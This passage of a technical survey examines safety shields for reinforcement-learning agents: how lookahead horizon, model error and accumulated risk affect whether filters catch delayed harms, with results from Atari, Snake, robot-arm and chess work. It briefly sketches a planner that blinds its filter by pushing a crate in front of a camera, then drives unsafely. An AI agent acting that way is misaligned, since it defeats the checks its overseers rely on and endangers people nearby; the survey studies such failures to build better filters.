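| 6 to 50 | 33.9 points | 5.25 | 0.15 |
| 50 to 100 | 9.2 points | 11.09 | 1.2 |
| 100 to 200 | 2.5 points | 7.03 | 2.8 |

At H = 200, only 1.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell to 1.24, so the agent was safe mostly because it achieved very little.

I would be wary of crediting all of this safety to foresight, since the limit stayed at 5 per cent while the horizon grew.

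If every way of continuing carries the same small risk per step, a limit of 5 per cent over 6 steps allows about 0.85 per cent per step, while the same limit over 200 steps allows about 0.026 per cent. Lengthening the horizon therefore also made the shield stricter, and part of the improvement may come from that strictness rather than from detecting delayed harms. An experiment that relaxed the limit as H grew could separate the two effects.

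The lost reward also has two causes. Brorholt and colleagues built another shield in the same way, but from the true probabilities. With that shield, the agent earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With the shield that had to learn the probabilities, the agent earned only 8.27 at H = 100, and 4.0 per cent of episodes were unsafe. So about half of the reward lost with the learned shield was due to its rough estimates of the probabilities.

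### Tasks where the horizon hardly matters

In the aircraft task, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random, and its own aircraft sometimes fails to follow instructions. Episodes last 20 steps, so longer horizons add nothing. Increasing the horizon from 6 to 12 steps didn't make the agent safer. Most of the time, the shield found no action that met the 5 per cent limit and had to allow the actions closest in risk to the safest one.

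In the antlion task, the agent is an ant that must get round a stationary predator and may slip towards it when close. In the sinkholes task, the agent may slip in a random direction and fall into a hole. Both harms probably follow within a few steps of going too near, so a horizon of H = 6 covers them. In the antlion task, 3.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe at both H = 6 and H = 200, and the agent earned more with the shorter horizon (6.42 against 5.33). The sinkholes agent earned more with longer horizons (57.18 at H = 200 against 48.50 at H = 6) but was no safer.

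Some risk remains on these tasks at every horizon, partly because the shield applies its limit to each decision separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such limits don't cap the total risk, because an agent can take several risks in a row that are each within the limit.

### Atari games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games on the Atari 2600, an early games console. The properties include not losing a life, staying on the court in a basketball game and not letting a gun overheat. The researchers tested well-known learning agents, each from 30 slightly different starting points. Every agent violated 24 of the 43 properties at least once, and only 4 properties held for all the agents.

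The *bounded-prescience shield* had a perfect model, because it could run the game's own emulator forward from the current state. It checks whether the agent's first choice of action has a continuation of H steps without a violation. If not, it tries the agent's next choice, until an action passes or none are left. If no action passes, the shield allows the agent's first choice anyway, whereas a predictive filter with a backup plan would still have a safe action available.

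Giacobbe and colleagues call a property *shallow* if a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames before any violation, which means the required lookahead is short. Overheating the gun is an example, because the agent can avoid it by not firing in the frame just before. They tested the shield with H = 5 on two agents, DQN and IQN, both neural networks that learn how much reward each action is likely to bring. With the shield, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties without retraining. For the simplest properties, a horizon of 3 was enough.

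The shield had no measurable effect on many of the other properties. DQN failed 26 of the 43 properties in all 30 of its runs, with or without the shield, and IQN did the same for 21. Not all of those properties necessarily need a long horizon. Some demand nearly perfect play, such as scoring a strike with every throw in Bowling. A single violation also makes a whole run unsafe, so a shield could prevent nine violations out of ten in every game and still score zero.

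Delay is clearly the problem, though, with another Bowling property, which forbids throws that miss all the pins. Giacobbe and colleagues class this as a minimum requirement for playing the game at all, but the miss comes hundreds of frames after the throw that caused it. A shield with H = 5 can't detect the miss until the ball is most of the way down the lane, so it doesn't block the bad throw. Preventing the miss would take a very long horizon, even though the task is easy for a person.

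### Why the Atari shield stopped at five steps

The shield's search grows with depth in the same way as a planner's. With the 18 actions of an Atari game, there are up to 18^H sequences to check:

| H | Sequences in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 1,889,568 |
| 10 | about 3.6 trillion |

At a million sequences per second, the worst case takes about 2 seconds at H = 5 and 41 days at H = 10. This kind of search is therefore infeasible for Bowling, which requires a horizon of several hundred frames.

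The shield usually needs far less time, because it first checks what the agent would do if left alone and searches for alternatives only if that leads to a violation. It also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next. But it can stop early only when it finds a safe sequence. The calculation is therefore slowest in the most dangerous situations, when failure is inevitable within H steps and the shield has to rule out every sequence.

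Brorholt and colleagues could use a horizon of 200 because their tasks have at most 2,000 states. A computer can work backwards through a table of that size, so doubling H only roughly doubles the work. An Atari game's memory holds 128 bytes, which allow 2^1024 different states, a number with 309 digits, so no such table is possible. Later shields have looked further ahead in games by predicting with a learned, simplified model, though such models introduce their own errors. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a horizon of 15 for one of these shields.

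### Counting decisions instead of steps

A shield can look further ahead if it searches only the steps where the agent has a real choice. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake moves through corridors collecting apples of its own colour, and can choose a direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of a collision for each way out of the next crossing, assuming that the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards. It uses a model of how likely the other snake is to take each turn.

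The calculation still grows exponentially with H, because a longer horizon takes in more crossings for both snakes, but it starts from a much lower base than in the Atari games. Up to H = 17, it always took less than a second. At H = 20 it took under a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst, and at horizons close to 30 it took more than 10 seconds on average and minutes at worst. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this would still be fast enough in a factory where each robot's task takes minutes.

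With H = 15, the agent never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, it won 96 out of 100 games with the shield on, compared with 54 for an agent that had trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues didn't repeat these games with other horizons, so although 15 steps were enough here, we don't know how many collisions a shield with a shorter horizon would have missed.

They recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points. Otherwise, the shield may approve a corridor without checking whether the snake can get out at the other end. The crossroads task fits this advice quite well. The agent's only decision comes 100 steps before the end of the road, and the shield had no effect until H was close to 100. Bowling may be similar. If the player's inputs made no difference after the ball left the hand, a shield that took this into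 account could simulate each possible throw once, all the way to the pins, instead of trying 18 actions in every frame.

A shield's lookahead can also make it harder for the planner to learn about danger. In further experiments, Könighofer and colleagues trained neural-network agents to win by cutting off the other snake, and then ran each of them for 1,000 games with and without a shield:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
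| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four did about equally well, and none lost through a collision. Without it, the agents that had trained behind a shield did worse, even those that had received penalties for blocked actions. Könighofer and colleagues think this may be because a shield penalises an action well before the collision it could lead to, so the agent has trouble connecting the two. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

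### Two steps are better than one

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) tested much shorter horizons in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. Their shield makes unsafe actions less likely rather than blocking them outright. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of an obstacle in front of a car, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90 per cent of the time. Accelerating is then safe with a probability of 0.28. The shield multiplies the planner's probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, which is 0.28 for accelerating, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

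One experiment varied the horizon in a game like Pac-Man, where the agent collects stars and must avoid moving ghosts. The shield receives a sensor reading for each nearby cell that a ghost could come from. Reward and violations are measured on scales from 0 to 1, and the violations are those that happened during training.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
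| Sensor readings | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Size of the compiled safety program | 116 | 1,073 | 8,246 | 373,676 |
| Evaluation time | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 0.66 s | 27.39 s |
| Reward | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | no result |
| Violations | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | no result |

The second step of lookahead cut violations by about 21 per cent, and the third cut them by another 12 per cent. The agent's reward also rose slightly, which makes sense because the game ends when a ghost catches the agent. Each of these steps made the evaluation about eight times slower, and the fourth slowed it by another factor of 41.

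The two-step version assumes that the agent carries out its action and then stands still while the ghosts may move to any neighbouring cell. It therefore overestimates the risk of actions that are safe only if the agent keeps running. A shield that also considered the agent's next moves would estimate this risk more accurately, but would take even longer.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, avoid the search by training neural networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure, so a longer horizon doesn't add sequences to check. The method suits falls because they often start with a small event, such as a foot scuffing the ground, and become unavoidable only several steps later. In simulation, longer horizons were better at preventing these delayed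 failures, but they made the networks harder to train and could make the shield too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

### Which harms reward a longer horizon

A longer horizon helps most when an action commits the agent to something it can't undo before the harm arrives. The relevant delay runs from the last decision that could have prevented the harm to the harm itself. After a bad throw in Bowling, the agent may have no useful decisions left, so extra lookahead doesn't help until it covers the whole delay. An agent near a gravity well can often still turn back, although this gets riskier as it gets closer, so a slightly longer horizon prevents some additional crashes. When the danger is a hole in the next cell, there is hardly any delay to cover, and the remaining harm is due to chance.

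Designers with a simulator can estimate this delay before they choose H. As the definition of a shallow property suggests, they can rewind a recorded failure to the last point where a different choice would have prevented it. The longest rewind in a large collection of failures gives only a minimum for H, because the planner may later find ways to fail that aren't in the collection. In the crossroads task, however, a single slip near the end of the risky road would be enough to show that a horizon of 75 is too short, because rewinding it would lead back to the first step.

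## When does a longer but cruder prediction make a filter worse?

In the crossroads task, a shield with a horizon of 100 steps stopped a harm that it had missed with a horizon of 75, but it worked from a small table of states. A filter that has to learn how the world behaves, for example from camera images, predicts step 100 from its own prediction of step 99, and so on back to the present. Each extra step lets the filter predict later harms but also adds error.

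### How prediction errors build up

Suppose the filter for the smoothly braking car assumes the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second per second, but they deliver only 4.5. Its prediction of the car's position under full braking is wrong by 0.25 metres after one second and by 4 metres after four. Errors can grow much faster. In the earlier system where a number doubles at every step, an error of 0.001 grows to more than 1 after ten steps, although the number is only allowed to range from −1 to 1.

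When outcomes are random, the model's probabilities can be wrong too. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that simulates many runs in a learned model, with the planner choosing the actions, and counts how many stay safe for n steps. Let α be the model's largest error, across all states, in the probability of any set of next states. If the model and the real world start in the same state, each step adds at most α to the chance that the simulated run differs from the real one, so the model's failure probability over n steps can be wrong by up to αn.

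To keep the total error within ε, the paper's theorem requires α to be at most ε/n. With ε = 0.05, that is 0.0033 for 15 steps and 0.0005 for 100 steps. These limits are slightly generous, and a cautious designer would halve them. The proof allows ε/2 for the model's error and bounds that error by αn/2, but the error can be nearly αn. For example, if a system never fails but its model gives a failure probability of α at every step, the model's error over n steps is 1 − (1 − α)^n, which is close to αn when αn is small.

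The other half of ε covers chance variation between runs. The theorem requires at least

m = (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

simulated runs, where δ is the acceptable probability that the sample misleads the filter. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 4,240 runs. The number doesn't depend on the horizon. More runs can't correct the model either, since a million runs of a wrong model only give a precise estimate of the wrong probability.

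Improving the model takes data. For a system with a finite number of states, the paper calculates how many tries of each action in a state are enough, and this number grows with 1/α². In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, it is about 12 million for a 15-step horizon and more than 500 million for 100 steps, again with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

These conditions are all sufficient but not necessary. They assume that every error pushes the failure probability in the same direction, and they count errors in states that have nothing to do with safety. A filter can work well with a much worse model than they require, but only experiments can show that it does.

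### A short simulation with an estimate at the end

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates a way to look further ahead without simulating further. A robot in a grid world can step onto a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. A shield that looks two steps ahead lets it step on, because the acid is more than two steps away. Goodall and Belardinelli add a *safety critic*, a neural network that learns to estimate the total discounted penalty for future violations if the planner carries on as usual. Once the critic has learned that the belt's squares carry a high penalty, the shield only has to simulate as far as the belt.

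The critic's discount factor, γ, gives the filter a new effective horizon. A violation 30 steps after the end of the simulation counts for 4 per cent of its full penalty when γ is 0.9 and 91 per cent when γ is 0.997. By the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ), the critics' horizons are about 10 and 333 steps.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding* simulates 15 steps, because errors accumulate in longer simulations, and uses a critic with a discount factor of 0.997 to extend the lookahead to 30 steps. A violation carries a penalty of 10, and a simulated run counts as safe if its total discounted penalty is below 10 × 0.997²⁹, or about 9.17. A violation that is sure to happen at step 30 has a discounted penalty of 9.17 and fails the test, while one at step 31 has a penalty of 9.14 and passes. The critic would have to be accurate to about 0.3 per cent to distinguish the two.

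A bigger weakness is that the critic estimates an average cost. If a run ends in a state with a 50 per cent chance of a violation in the next few steps, its estimated cost is about 5, and it counts as safe. Even if every run ended like this, the shield would allow the action. The test therefore suits the conveyor belt, where failure is certain, better than a risk that starts after step 15 and may not lead to failure.

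The shield still did well on five Atari games, where the violations included crashing a car in Enduro and running out of oxygen in Seaquest. The planner was DreamerV3, an agent that trains inside a *world model*, a neural network that compresses what the agent observes into a short list of numbers and predicts how they will change. These are the results of 10 million steps of training:

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
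| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell by 21 to 97 per cent, and the best scores rose or barely changed. But on Enduro, two other learning agents without a shield had fewer violations than the shielded one. Each figure comes from a single training run. The comparison also doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because the horizon was the same throughout and there was no version without a critic.

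### Optimistic errors

A *latent safety filter* relies on a learned estimate even more heavily. It simulates one step in a world model and looks up the safety of the resulting state, as a filter with a precomputed reachability value does. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, developed the method for harms that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling. People label examples of failure, and a network learns a safety margin l(z) from them, where z is the compressed state. Another network then learns the value V from runs imagined by the world model:

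V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

With γ close to 1, this is nearly the exact reachability recursion. Errors in the world model still matter, but they enter V during training.

The method works with many kinds of world model. In one of the systems Nakamura and colleagues built, the compressed state has 544 numbers, far too many to calculate V exactly. The network therefore only approximates V, which adds another error to those of the world model.

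A world model can make a dangerous action look safe if its training data contain no examples of the danger. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model of a simulated car on data in which the car never entered a forbidden area. When the car's planned actions would take it into that area, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions will approve driving into the area.

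Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure in its own right. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without making the top one fall off. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
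| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Disagreement counts as failure | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Any uncertainty counts as failure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The version that reacted to any uncertainty also reacted to randomness that more data could not remove. It prevented slightly more failures than the version that reacted only to disagreement, but it left so many attempts unfinished that the arm succeeded less often than with no filter.

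Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car enters a slippery zone and travels 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicts. The networks' disagreement hardly changes, and the car hits an obstacle.

After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures its prediction error by comparing the state it predicted with the state it infers from the new camera image. It uses past errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, searches within that radius for the least safe state, and decides as if the system would be in that state. In the car example, the measured error jumped as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car clear of the obstacle.

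The filter was also tested on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs with recorded movements. When the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing attempts as this one. The search roughly doubled the computing time, to 40 milliseconds per step, which was still fast enough for the robot's 15 decisions per second.

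This filter can react only after the model has made a visible mistake, so its warning would come too late if the slippery zone began right in front of the obstacle. Disagreement between networks can give an earlier warning when the model predicts something unfamiliar, but the networks may not disagree. The statistical guarantee is also modest. With the settings for the real robot, there is at least a 75 per cent chance that errors exceed the radius in no more than 45 per cent of steps plus an allowance that shrinks over time. The guarantee covers prediction errors and does not limit how often the robot fails.

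### Pessimistic errors

Designers can guard against optimistic errors by assuming the worst case, but a worst-case bound usually grows with every simulated step. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with half a metre to spare on each side, and each simulated step can add 0.1 metres of position error. After six steps the bound reaches past both walls, so a filter with H = 6 stops the robot, while one with H = 5 lets it continue. The real robot could stay in the middle by correcting its steering at every step. Because the bound ignores these corrections, a longer horizon makes the filter more likely to block safe actions.

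A filter that estimates the probability of an unsafe outcome must allow for more model error as its horizon grows. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding* sets a risk limit of 10 per cent and allows for an error of 9 percentage points, so the shield passes an action only if at least 99 per cent of simulated runs are safe. If the model's error is 0.001 per step, the worst-case allowance for it is 1.5 percentage points at 15 steps and 10 points at 100. Beyond 100 steps, the allowance exceeds the risk limit, so the shield can't certify that any action meets the limit, even if every simulated run is safe.

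Goodall and Belardinelli point out that a designer could instead relax the threshold by the possible error. The shield would then rarely block an acceptable action. But with the figures above, it would pass any action with an estimated risk of up to 19 per cent, and the true risk of such an action could be as high as 28 per cent.

Seo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated car with three settings for how much disagreement the filter tolerates:

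| Tolerance | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated on held-out data | 93% | 95% |
| Looser | 98% | 43% |

Here the stricter setting increased safety by one percentage point and reduced freedom by eight, while the looser setting missed most of the unsafe states. Caution can have a larger downside on harder tasks. In Cao and Bansal's simulations, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures when the world model no longer matched its surroundings, but it often kept the robot arm from finishing its task.

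A designer may reasonably prefer pessimistic errors, because a stalled robot can usually try again, while damage such as a broken vase is permanent. But pessimistic errors can also prevent an agent from collecting the data that would correct them, which is a problem when the filter is still learning. If the agent acts on an optimistic error and something goes wrong, the model can learn from the accident. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* gives the extreme case of an untrained model that happens to label every state unsafe. To avoid this, the paper keeps its shield off until the model's error in predicting violations stops falling, which leaves the agent unprotected during the period when it has learned the least.

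### Small permitted risks that add up

Even with a perfect model, a filter can allow too much risk over time if it ignores the risks the planner has already taken. Suppose its horizon is 20 steps and it allows a 5 per cent risk of failure in each window of 20 steps. If the planner uses the whole allowance in 20 successive independent windows, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

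To keep the total at 5 per cent, the filter could allow only about 0.26 per cent per window. It would then block many more actions, and the total would still exceed 5 per cent on a longer mission.

Heck and colleagues show why a shield needs memory. In one example, an agent can take two optional gambles, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure, and then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. If the total risk of failure is limited to 20 per cent, the agent can take one gamble (19 per cent in all) but not both (27.1 per cent), so the shield should permit the second gamble only if the agent skipped the first.

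Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an unsafe action that is certain to cause a failure, and the limit on total risk is 50 per cent. An agent that would take the unsafe action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is not. The shield observes the agent in only one room, so it can't tell the two apart. Heck and colleagues use this case to prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can guarantee the limit for every planner without interfering with any planner that is already safe enough.

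They therefore build shields that guarantee the limit but sometimes block a planner that was safe anyway. Such a shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds riskier choices that the agent has proposed, together with the history that led to each one, as long as the worst permitted behaviour stays within the limit. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone with a planner that ignored safety and a limit of 20 per cent:

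| Shield | Total risk | Actions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Separate limit on each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Guaranteed total, no memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |
| Guaranteed total, with memory, built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The shield with a separate limit on each action never intervened, and the drone exceeded the total limit. The guaranteed shield with memory allowed more than twice as many actions as the one without memory.

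Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining risk allowance to the state. The planner starts with an allowance p. Each time it acts, it must assign a new allowance to each possible next state. The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than its own unavoidable risk. For example, a planner with 5 per cent left and a 10 per cent chance of meeting an icy road could assign 50 per cent to the icy road and nothing to the dry one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that these rules keep the total probability of failure at or below p, however long the system runs.

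This also handles the two-room case, because the planner has to commit before the coin lands. It can put its whole allowance on one room, but it can't keep the fatal action available in both. The shield gets the information it was missing, but the planner must now be designed to work with the shield, so the two are less separate.

In the tests, the shielded agents stayed within their risk limits throughout training. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, episodes of 1,000 steps and a 1 per cent limit on total risk. A shield that allowed a 5 per cent risk in every 20 steps could let the total reach 92 per cent over 1,000 steps. On tasks where the direct route was dangerous, the shielded agents learned much more slowly than unshielded ones because they had to find another route.

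Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer knows all the probabilities that matter for safety, and Heck and colleagues assume a fully known model. If the model is learned instead, it must be very accurate to enforce a limit on total risk. In the Pac-Man task, the error in the failure probability is bounded by αn, the per-step error times the number of steps. Keeping that error within one percentage point over 1,000 steps therefore requires a per-step error of at most 0.00001. This is about 300 times smaller than the per-step error that keeps a 15-step shield within five percentage points.

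## What changes when the planner looks further ahead than its filter?

That accuracy requirement guards against the worst case, in which the planner heads for exactly the situations the model gets wrong. Whether a real planner does this depends on what its designers reward it for and how far ahead it plans.

### Harm, filter and planner

Suppose an action makes a harm unavoidable, and the harm happens at step D, counting the action as step 1. Let E be the filter's effective horizon and P the planner's horizon. If E is at least D for every harm in the failure set, and the filter's model is correct, the filter blocks every action that would make a harm unavoidable, so P doesn't affect safety. If E is shorter than D, the filter passes the action, and only the planner can prevent the harm, by choosing a different action.

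| D | E | P | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | The filter blocks the action |
| 10 | 15 | 1,000 | The filter blocks the action |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | The planner may take the action by accident or for a quick reward |
| 50 | 15 | 1,000 | The planner takes the action if it pays in the long run, and avoids it if the harm costs too much |

So comparing how far ahead the planner and filter look isn't enough to tell whether a system is safe. The system in the second row is safe even though P is far greater than E. In the crossroads task, P was only about 10 and the shield looked up to 75 steps ahead, but the agent still took the risky road.

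E can differ from one harm to another. A filter that assumes dry asphalt may look far enough ahead for a dry road but not for ice. If a harm isn't in the failure set, its E is zero.

### When foresight causes a harm and when it prevents one

Suppose a planner behind a filter with E = 15 must choose between two routes. Route A is harmless and earns 5 points now. Route B earns 10 points after 30 steps and commits the system to a harm at step 50, which the filter can't detect. The harm doesn't reduce the planner's reward.

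With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner values route B at 10 × 0.9³⁰, or 0.42 points, and takes route A. With a discount factor of 0.99, route B is worth 7.40 points and the planner takes it. The planner switches to route B at a discount factor of about 0.977, or a horizon of 44 steps by the rule of thumb. Here the short-sighted planner is safe because it puts too little value on the reward that would lead it into the harm.

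Now suppose route B gives the planner its 10 points at once, and the harm comes after 20 steps and subtracts c points. Route B is then worth 10 − cγ²⁰, so the planner avoids it only if c is greater than 5/γ²⁰.

| Discount factor | Value of B if it pays after 30 steps | Cost c that deters the planner if B pays at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 41.1 |
| 0.95 | 2.15 | 13.9 |
| 0.99 | 7.40 | 6.1 |
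| 0.999 | 9.70 | 5.1 |

If the harm carries a 20-point penalty, the planner with a discount factor of 0.99 avoids route B and the one with 0.9 takes it. The filter fails to detect the harm in both versions of the example. Looking further ahead makes the planner more dangerous when the reward is delayed and the harm carries no penalty, but less dangerous when the reward is immediate and the penalty is large.

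Designers can use this by penalizing the planner for harms the filter would miss. In the first version, a penalty of about 4 points for the harm at step 50 is enough to make the planner with a discount factor of 0.99 choose route A again. But designers can only penalize harms they have thought of. If a filter misses a harm because its horizon is too short, its designers know about the harm and can add a penalty for it. If they left the harm out of the failure set because it didn't occur to them, they probably didn't add a penalty for it either, and a longer planning horizon is then more likely to do damage.

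### Can a stronger planner outpace its filter?

A planner that searches more widely is more likely to find a filter's mistakes. Suppose that one in a million of the plans a filter would pass leads to a harm it can't detect, and that the planner rates these harmful plans highest and so chooses one if it finds it. A planner that compares a thousand random plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. With the same filter, the chance is 63 per cent for a million plans and 99.995 per cent for ten million.

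A planner with a long horizon can also prepare for an action that its filter would otherwise block. A warehouse robot could push a crate in front of the camera that its filter relies on, then drive at full speed through an area where people walk. Moving the crate harms nobody, so the filter allows it. Afterwards the filter's data show an empty floor, and the filter approves every action.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder even to top players, who understood only later how good it was. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When people specify a goal imperfectly, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and human overseers may not be able to tell which.

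If the filter's safe set is valid, a planner that looks further ahead still cannot find a plan that passes the filter and leads to failure. To reach a failure, the system must leave the safe set at some step, and the filter blocks any action that would take it out, whether the planner picked that action at random or as step 400 of an elaborate plan.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves this for planners that learn by trial and error. An action is safe here if every possible next state lies in the viability kernel. A *perfect* filter passes all safe actions unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. With such a filter, the system never fails during training, whatever learning algorithm the planner uses. An algorithm that would settle on a solution without the filter also does so with it. If the planner learns the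 best policy available with the filter in place, the planner and filter together earn as much reward as the best policy that never causes a failure.

The last part contradicts the common assumption that a filter must reduce performance. A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every other policy into a safe one, so a planner that learns with the filter in place is in effect choosing among all the safe policies. The theorem holds for any discount factor between 0 and 1, so the planner's horizon has no effect on safety.

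The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the system must start in the kernel, the kernel must not be empty, and the probabilities and rewards must not change over time. If every action carries a tiny risk of failure, the kernel is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. The filter must also use the exact kernel. If it used a smaller but still valid safe set, the system would still never fail, but the filter might rule out the best safe policy.

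Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated three-wheeled car with more than 40 measurements per step. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast round a circle inside a wall. One filter checked each state with a learned safety function. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a safe stop within a fixed number of steps.

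The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter with the learned function allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two learning methods that had no filter. Planners with either filter eventually earned at least as much reward as those methods.

If the simulator is accurate, a simulation that ends with the car standing still can't be wrong about whether a state is safe, but a neural network's estimate can. So the reply works for the simulating filter but not for the learned one, which still passed some unsafe actions that a planner could find. The experiments compared filters and learning methods, not planning horizons, so they don't show whether a planner with a longer horizon would have found more of these actions.

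Even a perfect filter protects only against the failures it was built to prevent. A collision filter, for example, won't stop the warehouse robot from dropping a customer's parcel into a skip.

### The horizon effect in chess

Chess programs had a related problem, which Berliner (1973) named the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. He described it in more detail in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). The best programs of the time searched about five half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and then scored the final position, largely by counting pieces. Anything the score didn't reflect had no effect on the program's choice.

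In one of Berliner's examples, Black can trap White's bishop, and White can't save it. A program playing White that searches three half-moves finds that moving the bishop away fails, because a black pawn then advances and traps it. But if the program first gives away a pawn, the search ends before the bishop is trapped, so it counts the bishop as saved and gives away the pawn. On its next turn the threat is still there, so it looks for something else to give away. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

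A filter that simulates H steps without a terminal condition makes the same mistake, because it ignores any harm after step H. If it also chooses the corrections, it may choose one that makes the later harm worse. Suppose a car is driving towards a closed barrier, and a truck close behind it can't brake. A filter with a short horizon may make the car speed up to stay clear of the truck for the next few steps, and the car then hits the barrier at a higher speed.

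Some programmers tried to fix the horizon effect by searching the best line two half-moves deeper. This exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two, and Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon alone wasn't enough. He proposed applying the same rules in the final analysis as in the main search, so the program would score only settled positions. A terminal safe set does something similar for a filter by requiring a plan to end where the system can stay safe.

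The chess analogy has limits. Lengthening the horizon solves the problem for many physical systems, such as the braking car, which needs a lookahead of four steps. Unlike the truck on the road, a chess opponent also looks for every weakness. More importantly, the chess program both makes the plan and misjudges it. When the planner and filter are separate, the planner may predict a harm that the filter misses, then avoid or accept it depending on its rewards. The horizon effect explains how a filter can treat a delayed harm as an avoided one, but it explains little about how a planner that looks further ahead will act when the filter makes that mistake.

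Berliner also described a *positive* horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain too early because a larger one lies beyond its search. In his example, the program trades an advanced pawn for a knight, even though making two bishop moves first would have guaranteed it a new queen. A planner that takes 5 points now over 10 later makes the same kind of choice, which happened to keep it safe in the two-route example.

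### A longer planning horizon behind a fixed filter

In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied a planner's horizon while leaving its filter unchanged. A simulated seven-joint robot arm with reduced motor power had to move a heavy object past an obstacle. The planner replanned every 0.04 seconds and had to keep each plan clear of the obstacle. The filter used a learned reachability value meant to cover an unlimited future.

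They ran every combination from 100 random starting states. A third version had no separate filter, but the planner had to end each plan in the safe set given by the same learned value. The table shows how many runs were free of collisions:

| Planner's horizon | No filter | Filter | Safe set inside the planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 steps | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 steps | 70% | 83% | 81% |
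| 10 steps | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 steps | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 steps | 84% | 82% | 88% |

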